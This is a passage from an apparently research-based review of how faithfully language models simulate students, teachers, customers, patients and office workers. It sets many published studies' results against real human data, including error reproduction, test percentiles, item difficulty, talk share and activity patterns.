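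*TeachLM* (2025) found that language models acting as tutors left students only 5 to 15 per cent of the talking, and most ended the conversation after 30 to 80 turns. Human tutors spoke about 72 words before letting the student speak, and their sessions ran to 150 turns or more. Tutoring differs from teaching a class of thirty, but the SimClass teacher's long contributions and the few questions in CGMI suggest that models playing classroom teachers also tend to explain at length.

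*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) tested an AI tutoring system on simulated students and then in a real class, so the simulation's predictions could be checked. The simulation was right about simple question-answering. It was too optimistic about the tutoring mode, because a good overall score hid the difficulties of students who knew less, and it was, if anything, too pessimistic about quizzes. It also missed a fault that made quiz questions repeat, which two real students noticed. One pilot can't establish how often such predictions fail, but because the errors went in both directions, lowering every simulated score would not correct them.

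### What transcripts leave out

All these comparisons use transcripts or codes in place of the lesson itself. Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter The Chat*, examined what these records leave out in an American maths class of 13- and 14-year-olds. The lead researcher observed the class seven times, interviewed four pupils, and showed them labels that GPT-5.1 had given to their own conversations.

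Things the words alone don't show, such as seating and tone of voice, shaped much of the talk. Two pupils, Malik and Luna, sat across a gap between two tables that made it hard to hear, and they kept working in silence when the teacher told the class to discuss in pairs. The teacher also banned talking for several minutes at a time. Carlos hardly spoke but worked steadily on paper, so a count of contributions would make him look far less involved than his talkative classmate Drake. Destiny said talking was much easier when she sat beside a friend. A "yeah" can mean agreement or nothing much, depending on the tone.

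A text simulation has none of this unless someone adds it. EduVerse includes seats and distances, and pupils who sit close together are more likely to interact, but its developers chose how close they have to be. A simulated pair might also fall silent for a reason unrelated to the furniture, such as a low score for willingness to speak. Their transcript would match that of a real pair kept silent by the furniture, but moving the tables would change only the real pair's behaviour.

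The pupils also disputed some of the labels. Ximena was working on a problem when she said "Math pisses me off", and GPT-5.1 marked it as off-task. She replied that she was talking about maths, just "not in a good way". Diego said "I feel like it's twenty-eight" and GPT-5.1 labelled it a claim, but he said he was only guessing and asked why there was no category for that. The codebook counts conjectures as claims, so GPT-5.1 had followed its instructions and Diego was objecting to the codebook itself.

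The pupils agreed with most of the labels, and four pupils from one class are too few to settle how maths lessons should be coded. They may also have misremembered their intentions. But the study does give a reason to distrust small differences between coded lessons. Measured against adult educators' labels, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.95 for questions but only 0.47 for disagreement. An apparent difference in how often real and simulated pupils disagree could easily come from coding errors.

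### What a fair comparison requires

To test a simulated lesson on adding fractions, researchers could record ten teachers teaching the lesson to real classes from the same plan. They would give the simulation the plan, the seating, the number of pupils and whatever each teacher knew about the pupils beforehand, but nothing from the recordings. They would then run it several times for each class.

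The ten real lessons show how much real lessons differ from each other, a baseline that SimClass and EduVerse lacked. If two real lessons from the same plan typically differ by 13 contributions in 100, a simulation that differs from them by 15 is doing well, and one that differs by 48 is not. The simulation should also beat a crude alternative, such as predicting the average real lesson every time. A correlation isn't enough to judge realism. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues list a system, Classroom Simulacra, whose simulated students correlated with real ones at 0.72, but a correlation can be that high even if every simulated student scores far too well.

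The same coders should label the transcripts of simulated and real lessons, using the same units and without knowing which lessons are real. Hiding the source is difficult because real speech is full of false starts and interruptions that reveal it, so researchers should also check the coders' accuracy on each set separately. Words and turns are safer units than time unless the simulation produces speech and pauses. If a live person takes part in the simulation, researchers should compare that person with someone in the same role in a class of people, and count the live person's talk separately from the agents'.

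Researchers should choose their measures before running a simulation and leave out any behavior the prompts ask for. It would be harder to design a simulation to match real lessons in who speaks, how unevenly turns are distributed, how often answers are wrong and what the teacher does after a wrong answer.

It takes less work to predict one turn at a time within a real conversation, as *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* does. The model then responds in almost the same circumstances as the real student did. But each prediction starts from the real conversation, so mistakes don't carry over as they do in a whole simulated lesson, where each odd reply affects the next. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that small biases in a simulator compound across agents and sessions, so a model that predicts single turns well may still produce an unrealistic lesson.

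Even a close match on all ten lessons would only show that the simulation matches lessons taught as planned. The researchers should also change something in half of the real classes, record what happens, and make the same change in the simulation without adjusting anything else first. The change could be as small as pushing together two tables like Malik and Luna's, to see whether pupils start talking in both versions.

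## Do simulated students know, err and talk like students?

Researchers can check a single simulated pupil more closely than a whole simulated class because they have better records to compare it with. Tutoring chats show what real pupils wrote, and exam records show how often pupils answer a question correctly and sometimes which wrong answer they choose most often.

### Predicting a student's next message

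In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Alexander Scarlatos and colleagues used 1,911 online chats from the learning platform Eedi, in which human tutors help middle-school students with multiple-choice maths questions. They trained small Llama models on 1,147 chats, used another 382 to adjust the settings and kept the remaining 382 for testing. They also told GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini to behave like a student, without training them on the chats. The researchers gave each model a real chat up to a certain point, had it write the student's next message and scored that message from 0 to 1 on seven measures.

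| What the score compares with the real message | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-5 mini | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of message, such as an answer or a request for information | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Whether the answer is right or wrong | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Whether a wrong answer contains the same error | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Estimated change in the student's knowledge | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
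| Meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Wording | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| How well the tutor's real next message would follow | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The trained model is far smaller than GPT-4.1 but does better on everything except correctness, and the correctness score is misleading. It is the share of the tutor's questions on which the real and simulated students are both right or both wrong. Most of the real students' answers are right, so a model can score well just by answering correctly. Suppose a student answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A simulator that is always right scores 0.60. A simulator that has the same error rate as the student but makes its mistakes at random scores only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average.

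The models did much worse at reproducing students' errors. When a real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt made the same mistake about 2 per cent of the time. The trained Llama models did so 5 to 8 per cent of the time, depending on their size and training. Even a version of GPT-4.1 that was given a summary of the student's behaviour in the chat it was simulating, including the student's errors, reproduced the error only 19 per cent of the time.

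This is a harsh test, since a real student who went through the same chat twice might make mistakes in different places. Scarlatos and colleagues point out that nobody knows the highest score a simulator could reach. A low score for matching errors therefore shows only that the simulated errors differ from this student's, and they may still be realistic.

Overall patterns are a fairer comparison, and they also differ between simulators and real students. The real students wrote 4.1 words per message on average. GPT-4.1 wrote 10.9, even when its prompt included an example chat with a similar student. Training overcorrected this to 2.3, probably because the program always picked the most likely continuation, which is often a short reply like "yes". The prompted models also wrote formal, punctuated sentences, asked for information too often, and too rarely just acknowledged the tutor or went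 off topic. Some real students write at length and some sound helpless throughout, but none of the simulators adapted much to the individual, so the simulated students all sound much the same.

Three people who had taught or tutored maths checked a sample of 190 messages, and their ratings mostly agreed with the automatic scores. They found that the trained model matched the kind of message 79 per cent of the time. However, they classed 71 to 83 per cent of messages as attempts at a mathematical answer, so a simulator that always attempted an answer might do about as well.

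### Playing an average fourth-grader

Many designers would be satisfied with a typical ten-year-old rather than a copy of a particular student. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, tested whether a model can play a typical student. They gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which American pupils take in grades 4, 8 and 12.

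To put models and pupils on one scale, they used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It says that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

They estimated each question's difficulty as b = ln((1 − p) / p), where p is the share of real pupils who got it right. A question that half the pupils get right has difficulty 0, and one that 27 per cent get right has difficulty 1. The average pupil has ability 0 by definition. A model with ability 1 has an even chance of getting the harder question right and ranks at about the 84th percentile of pupils. A model that plays an average pupil well should be near the 50th.

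The table gives percentiles in maths, first without a role and then with an instruction to answer as an average pupil in that grade.

| | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99 → 98 | 99 → 100 | 95 → 99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 → 98 | 99 → 98 | 96 → 97 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89 → 45 | 71 → 12 | 80 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 → 19 | 99 → 23 | 96 → 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 → 59 | 44 → 49 | 64 → 58 |

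The role hardly affected the two strongest models, but it pushed Qwen2.5 far below the average. GPT-3.5 Turbo played an average pupil quite well in grades 4 and 12 but a very weak one in grade 8. Mistral came closest overall, but it isn't very good at maths, so it was already near the average in that subject without any role. Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt worked across both subjects and all grades. The two models trained specially for teaching did no better than the general ones.

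Even scoring at the 50th percentile would not show that a model resembles an average pupil. The model could fail half the questions because it misreads long sentences, while pupils fail a different half because they haven't learned fractions.

Newer models are worse at imitating students when the prompt gives them a simple role. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used about 72,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to reading questions. The pupils got 69 per cent right. GPT-5.4 got 97 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 98 per cent, although the prompt asked each to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". The simulated pupils' scores were bunched so closely near the top that random guessing gave a more realistic spread.

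The researchers then limited what the model could remember. The model read the text and wrote down at most four facts. The program then deleted the text, and the model answered from the facts alone. The best version came within 3 percentage points of the real average. With GPT-5.4, the gap fell from 29 points to 13.

But these forgetful readers mostly fail on different questions from real pupils. When Balog and Bakken compared two halves of the real pupils, question difficulty in one half correlated at 0.90 with difficulty in the other. For the readers limited to four facts, the correlation with real pupils was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on the model. Random guessing reached 0.41, probably because a guesser, like a child, does better on true-or-false questions than on ones with several boxes to tick. In another version, the model looked for up to two facts relevant to each question.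 This raised the correlation to as much as 0.46, but the simulated pupils again got far too many answers right, so their scores were further from the children's than those of the four-fact readers.

### Which questions are hard

Exam designers want to know how difficult a question is before pupils see it, and two recent studies seem to disagree about whether simulated students can help predict this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found that 21 models judged difficulty poorly. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used simulated classes to predict difficulty and reached correlations as high as 0.82.

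The studies asked the models to do different things. Li and colleagues mainly showed a model a question with its answer and asked how hard the question was for people. The average rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medical licensing questions to 0.41 for maths questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, less than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Acquaye and colleagues also tried asking models directly, but about what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, and the correlations were close to zero. They got good results by having models answer 631 NAEP maths questions as 300 pupils of four ability levels, and counting how many of the 300 got each question right.

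Li and colleagues also tried role-play, but the models' accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 got 92.4 per cent of the SAT maths questions right as itself and 91.4 per cent as a weak student. On the reading and writing questions, it did slightly better as a weak student. In Acquaye and colleagues' simulated classes, however, pupils with a lower assigned level got fewer answers right. One reason may be that Acquaye and colleagues described what pupils at each level can do, while Li and colleagues deliberately gave little more than a label. The choice of models also matters, because if nearly every model gets a question right, their answers don't show how hard it is for people. In Li's study, at least 90 per cent of the models could solve 70 per cent of the medical questions that people found hardest.

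The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest, and they agree that the individual simulated students are not faithful to real ones. Acquaye and colleagues found that the simulated class and real pupils had the same most popular wrong answer on only 31 to 47 per cent of questions. They compare this with a chance level of 25 per cent for four-option questions. But only three of the options are wrong, so picking a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time, and the worst models did no better.

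A high correlation for the class is compatible with such errors, as an invented example shows.

| Question | Real pupils correct | Simulated pupils correct | Usual wrong answer, real | Usual wrong answer, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 + 2/5 | 90% | 98% | 3/10 | 2/25 |
| 1/2 + 1/4 | 70% | 94% | 2/6 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 + 1/3 | 50% | 90% | 2/5 | 1/6 |
| 3/4 + 2/3 | 30% | 86% | 5/7 | 6/12 |

The two columns of percentages have a correlation of exactly 1, because whenever the real figure falls by 20 points, the simulated one falls by 4. But the simulated pupils answer correctly far too often, and when they go wrong, they multiply the fractions, whereas the real pupils add the tops and the bottoms. The correlation also wouldn't change if the simulated pupils who failed were the ones who were supposed to be strong. An exam designer could use this simulation to put the questions in order of difficulty,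 but a trainee teacher would learn from it to correct a mistake that the real pupils don't make.

Averaging also improves results for a simulated class more than for an individual pupil. Suppose each simulated answer reflects a question's difficulty plus some random noise with variance σ². The average of n answers then has noise with variance σ²/n, so 300 poor imitations of a pupil can still rank the questions well. With one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, increasing the class from 50 to 300 raised the correlation for grade 4 from 0.62 to 0.69. Li and colleagues averaged GPT-5's difficulty ratings over several assigned levels of ability, which raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute this to noise cancelling out, not to successful simulation. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the simulated pupils share, which may be why the last 200 pupils added much less than the first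 100.

The figure of 0.82, for grade 12, is also the most favourable. It combines three models that the researchers chose for their top performance, apparently on the same questions. The best single model reached 0.78, and Llama 3 8B reached only 0.44. Giving the pupils varied first names instead of none raised the correlation for grade 4 from 0.62 to 0.72 in a class of 50, and the researchers can't explain why.

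Some researchers avoid role-play and use many different models as the class, so that the differences between pupils come from real differences in the models' ability. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reviews this approach and cites a correlation of 0.35 between estimated and real difficulty on questions from a database course.

Simulating individual students more accurately doesn't guarantee a more accurate simulation of the class, either. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, had six models predict how high-school students would rate feedback on biology questions. Information about each student's personality and earlier ratings improved the predictions for individuals, but in most cases it didn't improve agreement at the group level.

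### Keeping a mistake when the teacher objects

Exam questions don't show what happens when someone tries to teach the simulated student. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models a maths problem and a wrong answer, and had them play the student who gave it. A simulated teacher then responded in one of three ways. For a student who adds 1/2 and 1/4 by adding the tops and the bottoms, the helpful response is to find a common denominator. An irrelevant one is to think about multiplication, and an empty one is just to try again. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after the helpful, irrelevant and empty responses, the researchers' score is

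SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

A student who learns only from the helpful response scores 1, and one who reacts the same way to all three responses scores 0. On one set of problems, GPT-OSS-120B corrected itself 96 per cent of the time after the helpful response, 94 per cent after the irrelevant one and 93 per cent after the empty one, for a score of 0.02. The best score with a prompt alone was 0.14. Asking the model to explain its wrong answer first didn't help. Some models gave a coherent explanation that fitted the misconception, then dropped it as soon as the teacher objected.

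The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers did not tell the models what the misconception was, so a model had to infer it from the wrong answer. They also had no data on real students, some of whom would surely find their own mistake after hearing "try again". A realistic score is therefore below 1, but real children are very unlikely to benefit as much from irrelevant advice as from a good explanation. The guidance responsiveness score that Yang and colleagues used for StudentSim can't be used to detect this problem, because it counts every correction as a success.

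After Do and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B on examples of students who resist irrelevant advice, its score rose by 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.25 on another. But GPT-4o-mini wrote those examples, so the model learned to behave as the researchers think students should, which may differ from how real students behave.

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied similar lapses in conversations between human teachers and simulated primary-school pupils, whose instructions did specify their misconceptions. They analysed 130 conversations in which human reviewers had found at least one lapse. In a task on subtraction, 67 per cent of the lapses consisted of knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have had. Another 12 per cent were signs of inappropriate self-awareness, such as recognising the assigned misconception. (Since every conversation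 had a lapse, these figures don't show how common lapses are overall.)

The researchers then took the teacher's remark that came just before a lapse and gave it again to GPT-5.3, which had produced the original lapses. In the subtraction task, the model lapsed again 62 per cent of the time when given the remark alone and 88 per cent of the time when given the whole earlier conversation. Testing a simulated pupil with isolated questions may therefore make it look more reliable than it is. Some of the difference probably comes from the old conversation, in which the pupil may already have been too clever. When the model wrote the pupil's side afresh, the rate was 70 per cent.

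### What teachers noticed

Teachers who talk to simulated students notice some things that test scores don't measure. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had helped create MathDial, a collection of 2,861 conversations in which teachers tutor GPT-3.5 Turbo in maths while it plays a sixth-grader.

The teachers found the simulated students' confusion about maths and reactions to feedback fairly realistic, and their emotions the least realistic. Their own students feel frustrated, afraid or embarrassed when they are confused, and eight of the teachers said that some give up or go quiet. But the simulated students stayed positive and kept trying. One teacher noted that none ever said, "Forget it. I can't do it. I give up." The simulated students were also too attentive, wrote in complicated, technical language,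 and didn't ask questions to help themselves understand. Some agreed too quickly that they were wrong, while others kept repeating the same solution. Most of the teachers saw this stubbornness as normal, and many were also used to real students contradicting themselves.

The simulated students wrote 68 per cent of the words, while students in four collections of real teaching dialogues contributed 12 to 34 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because two of the collections come from whole classes and the other two from language tutoring. But the direction of the difference is probably right, since the model tutors in *TeachLM* did most of the talking too.

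Teachers in the original project rated 79 per cent of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. These ratings may partly reflect how easy the simulated student was to teach, which isn't necessarily a sign of realism. The student overcame its confusion in 83 per cent of the conversations rated typical and in only 43 per cent of the others.

The interviews cover only 12 teachers and an old model, and Martynova and colleagues warn that newer models may behave differently. But the results from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini suggest that at least the formal language persisted well after GPT-3.5.

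### Whether stronger models help

Most of the evidence suggests that stronger models are worse at pretending not to know things. In the Norwegian reading test, Gemini 3.7 Flash was less realistic than the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the experiment by Do and colleagues, the models that solved the problems best reacted least to what the teacher said. Acquaye and colleagues found that the Gemma models, which were mostly weaker at maths, predicted difficulty better than stronger Llama and Qwen models. This last pattern has clear exceptions. Qwen3 4B solved more of the problems than Llama 3 8B (93 per cent against 81 per cent) and also predicted difficulty much better.

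In the study of lapses in teacher conversations, by contrast, more capable models, up to GPT-5.5, generally lapsed less often in the same situations. This is probably because those pupils had detailed profiles of what they knew, what they misunderstood and how they reasoned. Stronger models are better at following detailed instructions, but a prompt containing only "fifth-grader" gives them little to follow. More reasoning does not reliably reduce lapses. GPT-5.5 lapsed slightly more often in conversation with high reasoning effort than with none, perhaps because working through a problem makes the model more likely to reach the correct answer.

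Another way to use a strong model is to have it predict a student instead of playing one. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) first has the model describe a learner from earlier answers, then predict whether the learner will go wrong on each new question, and where. Fixed rules turn that prediction into limits on the answer, such as one reasoning step and one specific error, and the model writes an answer within them. In one example, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and back at 15, and the question asks for the average speed. The model predicts that this learner will average the two speeds and answer 12.5 instead of the correct 12, a prediction that requires the model to be able to use the right method.

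All the methods in the comparison ran on Qwen3.5-397B. On a Brazilian school-leaving exam, real students got 39 per cent right on average, role-played students about 82 per cent, and the predicted students 38 per cent. On a set of Chinese third-grade maths questions, role-played pupils got only about 50 per cent right, compared with 83 per cent for real pupils, so role-play can make students too weak as well as too strong. The level of role-played students depends on the model and the prompt, and has little to do with the student being played. The predicted students' order of ability also roughly matched the real one, with rank correlations of about 0.7.

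These results are less impressive for individual answers. On the Chinese questions, the predicted and real answers were both right or both wrong 75 per cent of the time. A simulator that answered every question correctly would have matched the real pupils 83 per cent of the time. The main comparison also includes only role-play methods, and simply predicting that each student will do as well as before might also get the averages and the students' ranking about right.

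The result on errors is more interesting, because past scores can't predict those. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on two sets of tutoring chats, including the Eedi chats that Scarlatos and colleagues used. Their method reproduced real errors 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best role-play method. They counted an error as reproduced if the simulated one matched it in the type of knowledge involved, the step where it occurred and its general cause. This standard is looser than requiring the same mistake, since two pupils can misapply a rule at the same step and write different answers.

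## Teachers, patients, users and other roles

A language model playing a pupil has to hide most of what it knows. Playing a teacher should be easier, because a teacher is supposed to know the subject, explain it clearly and stay patient, which is close to what developers train AI assistants to do. But real teachers also lose patience, fall back on routine and misjudge what a pupil needs, and a model trained to be helpful may do none of these things.

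Few studies seem to compare simulated teachers with real ones. Those below mostly look at single decisions or replies, so they can't show whether a model would run a whole lesson as a real teacher would.

### Predicting a tutor and replacing one

Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, had models predict a human tutor's next move. In the MathDial conversations, teachers tutored a simulated student, and each teacher's turn is labelled probing, focus, telling or generic. A small Llama model trained on 1,947 of these conversations predicted the next label correctly 50 per cent of the time in another 537. GPT-4o, without that training, was right at most 36 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model that used only the previous two labels got 42 per cent. In conversations with real students on an algebra forum,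 where tutors' turns had 16 finer labels, the best F1 score was only 0.27.

The labels explain some of the low score. Even when GPT-4o could read the tutor's message, it chose the right MathDial label only about half the time, and human annotators also had trouble telling "probing" from "focus". Two good tutors might also make different moves in the same situation, so nobody should expect a score near 100 per cent. Still, GPT-4o was poor at predicting what these tutors did next.

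Language models are better at tutoring well than at predicting what a tutor will do. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) analysed 296 dialogues in which an expert tutor and seven language models replied to the same student's mistake. In 76 of them, a novice tutor also replied. Human annotators judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made clear what the student should do next. The larger models came close to the expert, and the novices did clearly worse.

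The models' style was less like the expert's. They pressed students less to check their answers and explain their reasoning, and their replies were longer, politer and harder to read. The novices differed from the expert in the opposite direction on length, since they wrote much less. A weaker model therefore doesn't make a realistic novice. Phi-3, the weakest model, was about as poor as the novices in quality, but it was long-winded like the other models. (The models' task was to tutor, and a model told to imitate a particular teacher might do better.)

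Teachers may even prefer AI tutors to human ones. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators with teaching experience compared human and AI tutors in 210 pairs of text conversations without knowing which was which. They rated the AI as more engaging, more empathetic, more concise and better at supporting the student. The result on conciseness conflicts with the previous study, perhaps because the models and prompts differed. These ratings are encouraging for anyone building a tutor, but a model that shows more empathy than ordinary teachers is a less realistic simulation of them.

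### Teachers who reason too well

In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave language models a laboratory task that people had done in an earlier experiment. A learner moves down a network of points and collects the reward at each one, but knows only some of the links between them. The teacher sees the whole network and one route the learner took, then reveals a single link to the learner.

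The best teacher works out what the learner probably doesn't know. Let T be a set of links the learner might know, P(T) its probability given the route she took, and V(T) the total reward on her best route if she knows T. The value of revealing link x is

U(x) = Σ P(T) · [V(T + x) − V(T)]

Suppose two sets are equally likely. In one, link x would raise her total from 8 to 12. In the other, she is also missing the link that leads to x, so x gains her nothing. Then U(x) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and a link that gains her 3 with either set is a better choice. A simpler teacher can ignore the learner and reveal whichever link has the largest rewards at its ends.

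People split into two groups. One seemed to reason about the learner and did well, and the other seemed to use rules of thumb and did worse. Most of the models scored near the optimum, and the weaker group was largely missing from their results. The networks that were difficult for people were mostly difficult for the models too, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.89 for seven of the models. GPT-4o came closest to people in both its average and its spread.

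A second experiment tested whether the models respond to a change as people do, which is the most demanding of the five standards of realism. Before teaching, some participants had to mark three links that the learner might not know. People taught better with this step, and still did after the researchers removed it. The models also marked sensible links, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Models already near the optimum have little room to improve, but that doesn't explain why some got worse. The task is a puzzle and very different from a lesson, so the result may not carry over to classrooms.

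The design of a classroom simulation can also rule out bad teaching. The prompt in *EduVerse* describes an "experienced and professional" teacher, supplies the content for each step and calls for the behaviour that "best suits the context". The teacher can be strict, since she can criticise pupils and deal with those who are asleep, but nothing in the prompt would make her strict with the wrong pupil. A fixed script, like the one the SimClass teacher presents, produces a kind of routine teaching, but a real teacher can also stray from the script or forget what she was saying.

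### Novice instructors and recognisable roles

For *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) wanted examples of experts coaching inexperienced university instructors who were struggling. They recorded only four real sessions in two months, partly because of worries that recording would discourage people from asking for help. So they had GPT-4 models play the novices, and 18 experienced coaches held 123 typed conversations with them.

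Raters who compared four of these conversations with the four real sessions gave the real ones the top score on every criterion and the simulated ones slightly lower scores. The simulated novices' problems were sometimes too straightforward and came with too little context. A model with a problem written into its prompt can state it in the first message, whereas a real instructor may know only that a class is going badly. Four sessions are far too few to measure the difference, but the simulation served its purpose fairly well, because the researchers mainly wanted to collect what the human coaches said.

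Other researchers ask only whether a role is recognisable. In *Foundations of PEERS*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to simulate a lesson on climate change with one teacher and 20 pupils. Two professors, a student and a member of staff read three dialogues and guessed who was speaking, without knowing that a model had written them. They told teachers from pupils almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.99. They were much worse at judging a pupil's level, with scores of 0.35 to 0.44 for average pupils and 0.09 to 0.15 for above-average ones.

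The high scores are weak evidence of realism, since readers can recognise a teacher even in unrealistic dialogue. Arana and colleagues add that the pupils' behaviour, such as how often they took part, matched their assigned level. But the program sets how often each group takes part, so this mostly confirms that the program worked. The rule for who may ask a question doesn't separate the groups at the start. A pupil qualifies if 1 minus their knowledge level exceeds a threshold, but every pupil starts with a knowledge level of 0.5 or below and no threshold is above 0.3, so all 20 qualify. The researchers leave validation against real classes to future work.

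### Users of AI assistants

Human data on people who use AI assistants is much better, because developers want to test assistants without paying people to talk to them. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models to solve maths problems or write documents. GPT-4o then played the users. In the maths conversations, people wrote 15.5 words per message on average, while GPT-4o wrote almost 90. When given a profile of how the person tended to interact, GPT-4o wrote 23.5.

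The profiles also made the simulation more useful for comparing assistants. The researchers sorted the maths conversations into 27 groups by assistant and difficulty, then compared people's ratings in each group with a model's ratings of the simulated conversations. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 without profiles to 0.77 with them, and a simulated conversation cost 9 cents instead of $5.33. However, GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the conversation it then simulated, so the result may be worse for users with no recorded conversations. Readers can also learn little about any one user from a good ranking of assistants. In 34 cases, two people took the same maths problem to the same assistant, and in about a third of these only one got the right answer.

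Simulated customers have similar faults. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to an AI customer-service agent. The table compares the people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
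| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also tended to give all the details at once, and they rarely blamed the agent when something went wrong. This made the job easier for the agent, which succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. On an overall index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. When the researchers added their findings to a simulator's prompt, some behaviours became more realistic but others became less so, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

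The people in this study were paid to act as customers, so someone who has really lost a flight might be even angrier. Zhou and colleagues think simulators are still useful for quick, broad comparisons of agents, as long as people then repeat a smaller set of the tasks.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the realism of a simulated user affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, and 283 people compared the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with a role-playing model beat the untrained one 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while the one trained with a model trained on real users' messages won 58 per cent of the time. In an automatic test, a larger role-playing model brought no clear benefit, but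 a larger model trained on real messages raised the assistant's win rate from 68 to 75 per cent. The advantage was greatest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and absent in maths and coding.

This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who gave a score of only 62.0 to UserLM-8B, a model trained in a similar way. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. But their simulator had to follow detailed instructions about a flight or an order, which UserLM-8B does badly, while Suh and colleagues used ordinary conversations like those their model had learned from. Training on real people's messages may help mainly in situations like the ones those people were in.

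### Patients

In *A Multi-Agent Psychological Simulation System for Human Behavior Modeling*, Hu, Tong and Xu (2025) propose using simulated people to train teachers, health workers and others, because practising with actors is expensive. They think scripted scenarios and simple AI dialogues produce characters who are too consistent and rational. Their system divides each simulated person into several internal agents, such as anxiety and self-efficacy (the belief that one can succeed), which argue for two or three rounds before the person speaks. A virtual patient might be anxious and distrustful, and show relief only if the trainee gains some trust.

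The trainee can read the internal argument afterwards to see why the virtual patient reacted badly, but a real patient may have other reasons. If the designers assume that reassurance builds trust, a trainee who reassures the virtual patient will see trust go up. Hu and colleagues illustrate the system with a pupil who is anxious about maths. They suggest the virtual patient as an application, but have no human data to compare it with. Recorded consultations, especially ones where reassurance didn't work, could be used to test whether such patients are realistic. Until then, a trainee could use the virtual patient to rehearse what to say, but its relief isn't good evidence that the same words would work on a real patient.

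### A week in an office

Most of these studies look at what simulated people say, but *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks at what they do all day. The researchers filmed a shared office for a working week (43 hours) and sorted people's behaviour into six activities, such as using a computer, talking or being out of the room. They simulated the five people who were there most, using three language models and six ways of giving the program information about each person.

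In the table, divergence measures how much the simulated division of time between activities differs from the real one, with 0 meaning no difference. Real workers changed activity 26.7 times a day, and their day-to-day variation, measured in a similar way, was 0.097.

| What the program had about each person | Divergence in use of time | Extra or missing changes per day | Day-to-day variation |
|---|---|---|---|
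| Name and pronouns | 0.21 | −13.0 | 0.058 |
| Persona with habits the person described | 0.24 | −10.8 | 0.043 |
| Persona with habits inferred from the recordings | 0.19 | −15.0 | 0.064 |
| Persona and two real days as examples | 0.22 | −13.4 | 0.044 |
| Persona and statistics from the recordings | 0.010 | +38.0 | 0.018 |
| Inferred persona and statistics | 0.010 | +32.3 | 0.026 |

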